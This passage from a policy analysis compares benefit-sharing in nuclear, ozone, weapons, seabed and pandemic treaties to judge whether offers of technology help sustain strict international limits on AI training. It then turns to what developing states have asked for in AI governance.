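Gibbons thinks that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance has overshadowed its benefits for non-proliferation. She studies how governments decided whether to join non-proliferation agreements, the most important being the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and concludes that offers of nuclear technology were effective in persuading them once suppliers made their help conditional. Joining also mattered later, because a member that decided to seek the bomb would face more serious consequences than a country that had never signed.

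Case studies suit this question well. A statistical model may show that aid and membership are correlated, but records of a cabinet's deliberations can show whether ministers worried about losing a reactor contract. Case studies are less useful for estimating how many states the offer brought in, because finding one government that joined for the sake of a reactor shows only that this can happen.

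Gibbons and Fuhrmann could both be right, because Gibbons looks at whether states joined an agreement and Fuhrmann looks at whether they later sought weapons. An offer of aid might bring many states into a treaty and also make each recipient somewhat more likely to start a weapons programme.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 countries would join a treaty without any offer of aid, and 80 would join with one. (These numbers are invented.) Over twenty years, a country outside the treaty has a 10% chance of starting a weapons programme. A member that receives no aid has a 4% chance, and a member that receives aid has a 6% chance. Without the offer, the expected number of weapons programmes is

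50 × 0.04 + 50 × 0.10 = 7.

With the offer, it is

80 × 0.06 + 20 × 0.10 = 6.8.

In this example, aid makes each member 50% more likely to seek a bomb, as Fuhrmann would fear, but the expected number of countries seeking one still falls slightly because 30 more countries join. The result is sensitive to how much aid raises the risk. If aid raised a member's risk to 7%, the expected total would be 7.6, and the offer would have done harm. If suppliers withheld the most dangerous technology and the risk rose only to 4.5%, the total would fall to 5.6.

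The example also assumes that joining reduces a country's risk from 10% to 4%. But perhaps the 30 additional countries had no interest in a bomb and would have had a 4% risk outside the treaty too. The expected total without the offer would then be only 5.2, and aid would raise it to 6.8. The suppliers would have obtained signatures from countries that were unlikely to build a weapon anyway, and given them some of the means to build one.

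This possibility matters more to the overall verdict than the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Gibbons. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about high compliance applies here, since most of the treaty's 191 parties have never tried to build a bomb and many could not have. But some members did try. Ford said that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea had violated the treaty by seeking enrichment or reprocessing to support weapons efforts. Iran denies that its programme has a military purpose. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

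### Would members accept a stricter limit?

Neither set of studies tests whether treaty members later backed a stricter limit. An offer President George W. Bush made in 2004 comes close to such a test. He called the spread of civilian fuel-making a "loophole" through which states could obtain nearly everything they needed for a weapon. He proposed limiting enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that already had full-scale, working plants. Other countries would get reliable supplies of reactor fuel at a reasonable price if they obeyed the treaty and gave up fuel-making.

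On paper this looked like a good deal for most countries, since they would have been giving up technology they didn't have and apparently didn't want. Ford told the 2005 conference that more than 170 members had already decided that enrichment and reprocessing were costly and unnecessary.

Many of them refused anyway. Sokolski lists Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina among the states unwilling to give up what they regarded as a right to make nuclear fuel. Australia and Canada had commercial reasons, since they mine a lot of uranium and might one day want to sell it enriched. Goodman recalls that some governments suspected the plan was an attempt to take the technology away from them. Bush's plan would also have let countries with working plants keep them, adding a new division between haves and have-nots to the one already in the treaty.

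Article IV probably made it harder to persuade governments to accept the offer. A government with no plans for an enrichment plant could still object to surrendering an "inalienable right". The article gave members a principled reason to resist when a supplier wanted to restrict activities further removed from building a bomb, though it did not weaken the ban on nuclear weapons themselves.

A bilateral offer had more success than offers to every member at once, which had to satisfy countries with very different plans. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to forgo enrichment and reprocessing as part of a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The Emirates wanted reactors soon and had no fuel-making industry to protect, so the United States could offer something specific in return.

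The United States undermined its own case by offering benefits to a country that had stayed out of the bargain. In 2005 it began to negotiate a civilian nuclear agreement with India, which had tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea asked for similar treatment, according to Sokolski. The agreement may have served American interests in Asia, but it also showed other governments that a country could keep its bombs and eventually get civilian nuclear technology.

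Sokolski suggests that members could tighten the treaty by interpreting it differently. He cites Article V, under which nuclear-weapon states were to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for example by blasting out canals. Many governments in the 1960s expected such explosions to be useful, but ordinary explosives turned out to be far cheaper once the cost of cleaning up the fallout was included, and no country ever asked for a nuclear one. Governments eventually came to see any nuclear explosion as a violation of an unwritten rule against testing.

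He would read Article IV the same way, as protecting only activities that make economic sense and that inspectors can monitor well enough to give a timely warning. Much fuel-making would then lose its protection. But the precedent is weaker than he suggests. Governments dropped the promise in Article V because nobody wanted what it offered, whereas several countries have fought hard to keep the option of making fuel.

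### Peaceful uses at the 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty roughly every five years, most recently in New York in April and May 2026. Goodman predicted that a debate there over rights to nuclear technology would be "both bitter and pointless", because only wording that repeated the treaty without elaboration could win everyone's agreement. He advised delegates to discuss practical help instead.

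In *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, Shen (2026) nevertheless told the committee on peaceful uses that efforts against proliferation should not undermine the legitimate rights of developing countries. He objected to export controls that served geopolitical ends, asked for more aid through the IAEA, and advertised what China was sharing, including access to 12 nuclear research facilities. A frontier state can thus use a dispute over access to win support, even while it belongs to the group that runs the controls.

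The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The talks broke down mainly over a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The newsletter NPT News in Review also listed access and export controls among the conference's divisions, but these did not cause the breakdown. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) reports that the last draft still had a section on peaceful uses.

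The United States and Israel bombed Iranian sites under IAEA safeguards in 2025 and 2026, which raises a problem for any bargain that trades access for inspection. Many delegations pointed to Iran's long failure to cooperate with inspectors, and the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations as early as 2005. Others said that bombing inspected sites went against the treaty's principles. An earlier draft, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, urged all members to refrain from attacking peaceful nuclear facilities but did not name any country.

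A government deciding whether to admit inspectors will want to know whether they make an attack less likely. Inspectors can clear a country of suspicion, but they also learn where its equipment is. Scher and colleagues would permit military strikes against dangerous AI projects as a last resort, so a state that joined their coalition would have good reason to ask for a rule about attacks on facilities under inspection.

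### An agency that promotes and inspects

The same member governments watch how the IAEA runs its inspections and its aid programmes. Most of its aid has little to do with weapons. For example, it helps countries suppress the flies that spread sleeping sickness by releasing males sterilised with radiation, and it is trying to expand radiotherapy in poorer countries. Donors have given extra money to projects in countries that belong to the treaty, as a visible benefit of membership.

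Brown and Kaplow describe how these programmes led developing states to organise against a shift of the agency's attention and resources towards safeguards. A health ministry could point to a clinic the agency had equipped, but stricter inspections in another country brought its patients no visible benefit. A bloc of recipients therefore had reason to see more money for inspectors as a threat to its own projects.

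They also found the IAEA's review of projects weak. The agency could check what a government had declared at its reactors while another part of the agency paid for training that might be useful in an undeclared programme. A careful reviewer would have to judge a country's intentions, and might have to refuse help to a government with a seat on the board. Few international officials would want to do that, especially if other members believed they had a right to the help.

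The nuclear record supports the earlier worry that promotion can compete with enforcement. It doesn't prove that one agency should never do both jobs, since its aid work may also help its inspectors. In an AI agency, separate budgets would reduce the competition between the two, and the inspection staff could have the power to block a project that taught people how to train large models.

Sokolski's criticism of nuclear inspection makes this more urgent. In 2010, he claimed that the IAEA could not guarantee continuous monitoring of fuel at roughly two-thirds of the sites it inspected, and that it lost track of many bombs' worth of material each year at declared fuel-making plants. He is a determined critic, and material missing from the accounts has not necessarily been stolen. Still, if inspectors struggle to account for material even at declared plants, more aid will add to their work.

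### Other reasons to give up the bomb

Many countries had reasons to renounce nuclear weapons that had little to do with aid. American allies in Europe and Asia could rely on the United States to defend them, in some cases with nuclear weapons stationed on their soil. At the 2026 conference, some NATO governments wanted the final document to acknowledge that such arrangements had helped prevent proliferation among the host countries. These governments had an interest in defending the weapons against critics, but their argument is plausible. Without NATO, West Germany would have had a much stronger motive to build its own bomb.

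Superpower pressure also played a part. South Korea began work towards a nuclear weapon in the 1970s, and the United States pressed it to stop. Seoul could not easily ignore the demand because it depended on American troops for its defence against North Korea. It ratified the treaty in 1975, while it was buying reactors from North America. Scholars might therefore credit either the offer of technology or American pressure, depending on whether they looked only at the reactors or only at the alliance.

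Countries without a powerful ally had a different reason to join, because the limit itself could protect them from neighbours they feared. If Egypt or Indonesia gave up the bomb, it could hope that its neighbours would do the same, and inspectors would help confirm that they had. Ford described this assurance as the greatest benefit of restricting fuel-making, ahead of the fuel itself.

These reasons make it hard to tell how much the promise in Article IV achieved by itself. It probably helped most with governments that wanted nuclear technology and had no urgent need for a bomb. It could do little to restrain a government that believed its survival depended on having one. For example, a subsidised reactor would not have eased Pakistan's fear after India tested a weapon in 1974.

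### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that conditions need to be set before the technology is shared. Before 1974, suppliers shared nuclear technology with a country that had not accepted a general limit, and they could not take it back. Afterwards, they made membership and inspection a condition of further help. A frontier state could set similar conditions on access to new chips and new models, but it could not impose them on open weights that people have already downloaded.

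A country that imports reactor fuel gets electricity without learning to enrich uranium, much as a country with hosted access to an AI model can use it without learning to train one. The supplier can stop providing either. Bush's offer persuaded few countries to give up fuel-making in return for fuel, so governments, particularly those that care about technological self-determination, may be equally reluctant to sign away the right to train large models in return for subsidised subscriptions. The Emirati deal suggests that some would accept if the offer were specific and they had no industry of their own to protect.

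Brown and Kaplow's results suggest sharing finished AI applications, such as a tool for reading X-rays, rather than helping with the stages that lead to a dangerous system. Fuhrmann, however, found risk even in training scientists. That risk was greatest when the recipient also faced a security threat, so a supplier could reasonably be more generous to Malawi than to a country on the verge of war.

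The nuclear comparison is most misleading on price. The IAEA's $156 million of assistance in 2024 would come to about $820,000 for each of the treaty's 191 parties if spread evenly. That is very little for a promise never to build nuclear weapons, but it may have been enough because most governments gave up nothing they could have sold. A strict limit on AI would forbid systems that might diagnose patients and write software, so frontier states that budgeted for an AI bargain on the scale of the IAEA's aid would probably be offering far too little.

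A nuclear limit is also easier to keep fixed than an AI limit, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall sharply every year. The nuclear treaty could therefore last for decades without an amendment, whereas an AI treaty would have to keep lowering its ceiling. The suppliers' group tightened nuclear export rules without asking recipients, who still complain about it. To avoid repeating this, an AI treaty would have to specify how the ceiling will be lowered before anyone receives a benefit, and state that no promised access can exceed it.

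Inspectors would also have less time. Sokolski judges a nuclear safeguard by whether it would reveal a diversion early enough for other governments to prevent a bomb. Larger gifts of computing would need closer supervision because they could be used to breach a ceiling sooner. A gigafactory could breach a strict ceiling within hours, so monthly visits would be useless and governments would have to rely on advance approval of training runs or on controls built into the chips.

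Withdrawal is a further danger in both fields. A member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and the withdrawal procedure doesn't require it to give up the reactors and training it has received. Ford argued that suppliers should demand the return or elimination of equipment involved in a violation, but a supplier would need the recipient's cooperation or some way to compel it. The exit rule in Scher and colleagues' draft covers large chip clusters, but no rule could remove the knowledge a country's engineers had gained.

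Under the nuclear treaty, the powerful states also promised restraint, and access never fully substituted for that promise. After the 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said it was wrong for nuclear-weapon states to assume that others would keep their obligations if the nuclear-weapon states themselves neglected their duty to disarm. An AI limit could avoid part of this quarrel if it applied to frontier states from the start, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would.

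## What happened in other treaties that paid countries to take part?

The treaty that protects the ozone layer first restricted rich countries and later paid poorer ones to follow. Treaties on chemical and biological weapons, seabed mining and pandemics also promised benefits to poorer members, with more mixed results. This section compares what each treaty promised, what countries had to do to get it, whether they got it, and whether the rule later became stricter or looser.

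### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. A developing country could wait ten years before making the same cuts, as long as its use stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person a year. The treaty also mentioned subsidies and exchanges of research, but gave them no budget.

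This delay gave populous countries a very large allowance. At 0.3 kilograms per person, China's 1.1 billion people could have used 330,000 tonnes a year. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four followed the rules. The exemption therefore weakened the limit considerably, and China and India stayed out anyway.

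China and India thought that the countries that had damaged the ozone layer should pay to fix it. Industrialised countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs. China had twelve factories making the gases by 1989, and it proposed an international fund to cover the cost of replacing them. India also worried about depending on foreign companies for substitutes it could not make itself. Two-thirds of the Indian businesses that used these chemicals were small or informal, and the government was not sure how to find them all.

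When the members met in London in June 1990, they replaced the 50% cut with a complete ban by 2000 and created a fund of up to $240 million for its first three years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). China announced during the meeting that it intended to join, and a day later India's environment minister said she would urge her government to do the same. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 countries had joined since the London meeting. Membership thus grew while the limit became stricter, although concern for membership often leads to weaker limits.

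### What the ozone fund paid for

The fund pays what the Ozone Secretariat's text of *The London Amendment (1990)* calls "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. In an invented example, a refrigerator factory has to spend $3 million on new machines to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $1 million anyway to replace its old ones. The incremental cost is $2 million. With that grant, the factory can make as many refrigerators as before without CFCs, so it has less reason to ask for an exemption.

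The one exception was that the treaty also let developing countries receive some of the banned gas. Producers in industrialised countries could exceed their limits by 10% of an earlier year's output, or 15% once their own ban began, to supply the "basic domestic needs" of developing members. However, the treaty fixed these percentages in advance, and developing members would need less of this extra supply as their own cuts took effect.

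The treaty barred members from buying the listed chemicals from non-members after 1990 and from selling to them after 1993, unless the non-member could show that it was obeying the limits anyway. Pfluger concludes that payments were the main reason China and India joined, but adds that India also wanted to avoid the trade restrictions. The magazine Down To Earth, in *The road ahead*, calls the fund "pivotal" in getting developing countries to ratify. Because the payments and trade restrictions were combined, their separate effects are hard to measure.

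The London text also lets a developing country notify the other members if it cannot comply because it has received too little help. The members must then meet to decide what to do, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country before that meeting. Members of the ozone treaty can find more money or give one country more time while keeping the limit the same for everyone else, whereas the giver in the invented AI example was tempted to deal with a shortfall by raising the limit.

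### How the ozone rules tightened

The London Amendment let developing countries block stricter schedules if enough of them voted together. When members cannot reach consensus on faster cuts, a proposal now needs two-thirds of all votes, including a majority among developing members and a separate majority among the rest. Before the amendment, the two-thirds voting in favour had to account for at least half of the members' total use, but separate majorities were not required.

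Developing countries nevertheless accepted tighter rules under the Montreal Protocol. In 1992 members brought forward the industrialised countries' CFC ban to 1996 and added limits on HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs and had served as temporary substitutes. In 2007 developing countries agreed to give up HCFCs by 2030, ten years earlier than planned, and members agreed that the fund should provide "stable and sufficient" money for this. This is clearer evidence of paid recipients backing stricter rules than anything in the nuclear record.

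The payments were only part of the reason. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica had alarmed governments, and chemical companies wanted to sell the substitutes they were developing. Industrialised countries also switched first, so developing countries could see that the new equipment worked before their own deadlines.

HFCs replaced the earlier gases in many refrigerators because they do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate, so the Kigali Amendment of 2016 restricts them too. According to the Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), India must freeze its HFC use in 2028 and cut it by 85% by 2047. Frontier states could run into the same problem if they shared an AI model as a safe alternative and someone later found a dangerous ability in it. They would then need another alternative to offer and the money to pay for it.

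### Did the money arrive?

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund has paid out $3.90 billion of the $5.14 billion that donors pledged between 1991 and 2025. Payouts averaged about $110 million a year for 144 countries, a small sum for eliminating several groups of industrial chemicals. According to the fund, its three-year budget rose from $160 million at the start to $510 million in 1994–1996, as more countries joined and began converting their factories.

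About 91% of the approved spending that the fund breaks down by type of country went to countries that used large amounts of the chemicals. This is because the fund pays for incremental costs, such as the cost of converting CFC factories, and countries without those factories don't have that cost.

Contributions have recently been less generous. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029 (allAfrica, *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*, 2026). In November 2026, members settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money (allAfrica, *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*). The previous budget was a record $965 million (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026). Even so, 176 of the protocol's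 198 parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment. If the smaller budget delays projects, countries may use the clause on inadequate help more often.

Paying for substitutes did not stop all cheating. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how scientists used air measurements to trace a rise in emissions of one CFC after 2013, although a worldwide ban on its production took effect in 2010. The emissions later fell again. The ozone treaty relies mainly on governments' own reports, but scientists can check these against measurements of the atmosphere. Air sampling cannot detect a forbidden AI training run, so an AI treaty that relied on self-reporting would be much easier to cheat.

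### Technology promises in the weapons treaties

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons offered their members technology much closer to what they banned. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids members to develop or keep germs and toxins as weapons. Article X commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses, a phrase also used in the nuclear treaty. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains a similar commitment for chemistry, and under it members should not restrict one another's peaceful trade in ways that are incompatible with the treaty.

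Neither article gives an amount or a list of goods. To qualify, a country has to join, renounce the weapons and use what it receives peacefully. But a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and thiodiglycol, an ingredient in some inks, can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Both treaties forbid members to help anyone make the weapons, so a supplier can cite different articles of the same treaty to justify selling or refusing to sell.

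Suppliers jointly refused some sales. In 1985, after Iraq had used imported ingredients to make poison gas for its war with Iran, 15 countries and the European Commission began to coordinate their export controls in what became the Australia Group. The group later added biological equipment to its lists. Iran, India, Pakistan and others objected that a country could renounce these weapons, accept inspections and still have trouble buying ordinary industrial goods.

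The Australia Group's members seemed to accept part of this argument in 1992, when negotiators were finishing the chemical treaty. They agreed to review their controls, aiming to remove them for countries that fully complied. The treaty took effect five years later, but the group kept its controls, which can still apply to trade with treaty members. India, long one of the critics, joined the group in 2018. Developing countries did receive training programmes and small grants, but mostly not the freer trade that many of them had wanted.

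### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention began with no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union helped write it, then ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Other governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In the 1990s, members tried to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and laboratory visits.

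The dispute over exports continued in these talks. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to strengthen Article X, for example by letting a country challenge a supplier that had refused a sale. Western suppliers did not want an international body to review their export decisions. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements and gives two reasons for the American decision. Officials thought that a country could still hide work in undeclared facilities, and they feared that inspections would expose companies' secrets. They also complained that the draft could weaken export controls, which suggests that the dispute over Article X contributed to the failure. The dispute probably wasn't decisive, because a government that believed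 inspections would not work had little reason to accept them even if developing countries had dropped their demands.

The chemical treaty makes it even harder to blame the promise of technology for the lack of inspections in the biological treaty. Its members accepted a nearly identical promise and had the same dispute about export controls, but still agreed to much stricter inspection. Wasil and colleagues explain that any member can request a challenge inspection of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's 41-member council can stop the inspection. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so this power is largely untested. Chemical weapons programmes also tend to need larger and more distinctive plants than biological ones, which may explain why negotiators could agree on inspections for chemistry and not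 for biology.

Wasil and colleagues conclude from their cases that agreements use benefit sharing to encourage countries to take part, citing the help with peaceful chemistry and nuclear energy that members receive. These examples show that treaty-makers expected benefits to attract members, but not whether countries would have joined without them. The paper's cases also include the START treaties, in which the United States and Russia accepted detailed inspections of their nuclear forces without any technology in return. Each wanted the other's weapons limited, and that was enough while relations were good, but Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year.

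### The Law of the Sea

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention was far more specific about who had to share what. Part XI declared the minerals of the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind". A new International Seabed Authority would license mining and run its own mining business, the Enterprise, on behalf of all countries.

A company that wanted a licence had to propose two sites of similar value. The Authority could give it one and reserve the other for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable mining equipment or know-how on the open market, the company had to supply the Enterprise with its own on fair commercial terms. The company had a similar duty to developing countries that planned to mine a reserved site. The treaty also capped production, partly to protect developing countries that mined the same metals on land.

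The United States refused to sign, and President Ronald Reagan's government listed compulsory technology transfer among its objections. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. By late 1993 the convention had the sixty ratifications it needed to take effect, but nearly all came from developing countries, which had neither the money nor the technology to start mining.

Governments rewrote the deal in July 1994, four months before the convention took effect. A new agreement cancelled the production cap and the compulsory transfer rule, under which no company had handed over technology. The Enterprise and developing countries would instead have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could ask companies and their governments to help, on terms that protected intellectual property. Members also no longer had to finance the Enterprise's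 first mine.

The concession brought in most of the reluctant rich countries, with Germany, Japan, France and Britain joining within three years. The United States, whose objections had shaped the concession most, still has not joined. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

An AI treaty that compelled companies to hand over their training methods might meet the same refusal. The seabed case is weaker evidence on whether transfers loosen limits, because the production cap disappeared for other reasons. Mining states had opposed the cap as interference in the market, and mining companies had little reason to exceed it because metal prices were too low for seabed mining to be profitable.

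### The Pandemic Agreement

In the ozone and weapons treaties, developing countries received something for giving up a product or a weapon. The Pandemic Agreement, which member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, would instead reward them for quickly sharing samples and genetic data from any dangerous virus or bacterium they discover. The reward would be a fairer share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from the samples and data.

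The worry behind this bargain led Indonesia to stop sending bird flu samples to the WHO in 2007. Foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Under a later arrangement for influenza, the WHO asks manufacturers that use its laboratory network to contribute money and reserve some of their products. The Pandemic Agreement covers a wider range of diseases. Its target is for participating manufacturers to offer the WHO 20% of their production as they make it during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

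Governments left the details of this exchange to an annex, which they have not been able to finish. They missed their first deadline in May 2026. Countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* described the disagreement after another round of talks in July. Developed countries wanted users to be able to consult genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries would then share their data without any guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines, because nobody would know which companies had used the data.

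Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September negotiators were also still discussing the more basic questions of which pathogens the system would cover and which laboratories and databases would take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to the report, which was published by the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands. By 13 November, WHO members were aiming to finalize the annex by the annual assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), so the agreement is not yet binding on any country eighteen months after its adoption.

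Developing countries want guarantees first partly because of the timing of the exchange. Once a laboratory has published a genetic sequence, its government cannot take it back, but the vaccines might arrive a year later or not at all. The country has then given up its only leverage and has to rely entirely on the wording of a contract. In an AI bargain, a developing state could usually withhold its cooperation later, for example by refusing an inspection, so it might accept a less detailed promise.

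The delay also weakens the case for putting access and limits in separate documents. Governments took the contested exchange out of the main agreement so that they could adopt the agreement in 2025, but they made the agreement depend on settling the exchange. Developing countries could therefore hold up rules on pandemic prevention that they otherwise supported. If AI negotiators agree on a ceiling and postpone the benefits to an annex, they may face a similar delay.

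### Does it help to pay in something other than the restricted good?

The ozone treaty suggests that paying countries to take part supports a strict rule when the payment is something other than what the rule restricts. This hypothesis is consistent with the invented AI example.

| Treaty | What the rule restricts | What members were offered | How close were the two? | What happened to the rule |
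|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs and related gases | Money and substitutes, plus a small, capped supply of CFCs | Mostly different | Much stricter |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons | Civilian nuclear technology | Close, especially for fuel-making | Ban kept; many members resisted limits on fuel-making |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Biological equipment and knowledge | Close | Ban kept; no inspections |
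| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Chemical trade and training | Close | Ban kept, with strict inspections |
| Law of the Sea, Part XI | Unlicensed or excessive seabed mining | Seabed-mining technology | Nearly the same | Looser in 1994 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Nothing comparable; it requires sharing | Vaccines, tests and treatments | Does not apply | Not yet in force |

The ozone treaty fits the hypothesis well. The nuclear treaty fits in part, since its members kept to the ban on weapons but many refused to give up the civilian technology closest to a bomb. The biological and seabed treaties appear to fit, but other causes explain much of what happened in each. The chemical treaty doesn't fit, because its members accepted strict inspections along with a promise of closely related technology. The Pandemic Agreement shows that even offering something quite different from what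 the other side gives won't secure a deal if the recipients doubt that it will arrive.

These cases can't prove much. The hypothesis comes from the ozone treaty, so that treaty can't also serve as a test of it, and the Pandemic Agreement restricts nothing. That leaves four cases, of which three fit on a generous reading. If each case had an even chance of fitting, at least three out of four would fit

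(4 + 1) / 16 ≈ 31%

of the time. The real evidence is weaker than this, because the cases are not independent. The biological treaty borrowed its promise from the nuclear one, and the same governments quarrelled over export controls in all three weapons treaties. Someone who counted inspections as part of the original chemical bargain, or judged the nuclear treaty only by its ban on bombs, could also score the cases differently.

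Negotiators of an AI bargain would also have trouble finding a good substitute for the technology they restrict. A refrigerator that runs on a different gas keeps food just as cold, but a tool for reading X-rays does only a small part of what a banned general-purpose model might do. Engineers can calculate the cost of converting a factory, but nobody knows how much a country would lose by going without a model that does not exist yet. Pfluger doubts that negotiators can copy the ozone treaty where they lack clearly defined, feasible payments backed by a credible threat of sanctions, and AI fits that description well.

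Comparisons within a single treaty may be more informative, since they hold more of the circumstances constant. Pfluger compares two industries in China. Refrigerator makers earned a lot from exports and had to switch to substitutes to keep their foreign customers. Foam makers sold mainly within China, so they didn't face this pressure, and grants from the fund motivated them to switch. Payment seems to have mattered most where trade pressure was weak. Many developing states would be in the foam makers' position under an AI limit, because they export few goods or services that depend on advanced AI.

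## What do developing states ask for when AI limits are discussed?

The ozone fund's grants motivated China's foam makers. Whether an AI bargain could similarly motivate developing states depends on what those states want. Their leaders have described what they want at length since 2025, in summit declarations and at the United Nations, but they have said much less about limits on AI.

Joint declarations are imperfect evidence of what developing states want. Brics is a group of emerging economies that includes India, Brazil, South Africa and Ethiopia. It also includes China, a frontier AI state whose companies publish many of their models as open weights, so China gains when the group calls for open technology. A minister's speech is often a better guide to what one country wants, although ministers also say things to impress an audience.

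### Access, money and skills

The declaration with the most signatories came from the AI Impact Summit (2026), which India hosted in New Delhi in February. It lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The participants recognised the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain so that every country could develop and use AI, but they only "take note" of the charter meant to promote this access. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which sets no limit on training, requires no tests and does not make any benefit conditional on a country's behaviour.

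In July 2025, BRICS leaders called for open-source AI and worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge, according to Cardoso's *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (2025). They also claimed a right for all countries to "benefit from, develop, and use" AI, according to TechAfrica News' *A Seat at the Table* (2025).

Of the things developing states ask for, the right to develop AI is the one that a strict limit would threaten. A government with no large data centre could still object to a ceiling on training, much as many states without enrichment plants refused to give up the right to build them. In their published text, BRICS leaders also wanted AI governance to operate under national regulatory frameworks and respect sovereignty. That would be hard to reconcile with the American and Chinese inspectors in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

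At their next summit, on 12 September 2026, the leaders committed to carrying out the 2025 statement. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes them as supporting more accessible AI resources "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability". They endorsed both access and safety without making either conditional on the other. The leaders also wanted a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", which a subscription to an American company's model would not provide.

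Economic forecasts help explain why developing states want access to AI. The International Monetary Fund estimated in July that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade in the right circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). That would eventually be worth about $80 billion a year in a regional economy of roughly $2 trillion. A strict limit would probably prevent only part of this gain, since existing models could deliver some of it. The World Bank's even more optimistic forecast depends on countries first closing gaps in electricity, internet connections and skills.

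Developing states have asked for help with those gaps too. The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, held its annual ministers' meeting on 25 September. WAM's *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres stressed there the importance of the group's support for a global fund for AI capacity development. But Guterres also said that developing countries needed another $4 trillion a year to meet the UN's development goals, so an AI fund would compete with many other needs for donors' money.

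Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs identified. Delegates saw great promise in AI if countries built capacity as well as gaining access. They also wanted sustained investment to narrow the gaps in computing, data and skills; protection for human rights, and especially for children; and closer international cooperation. None of the four areas concerns limits on what anyone may train or release.

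### The capacity to test AI systems

Rwanda has asked for countries to get the capacity to test frontier models, which most of the treaty proposals leave out. In a speech at an event during the UN General Assembly in September, reported by KT Press, Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva said that countries that don't build these models should not just trust that they will work safely for them, because their people and conditions may differ from those the developers had in mind. Most states cannot assess a frontier model today, he said, so "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial." He offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a regional host for shared testing, where experts would help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems.

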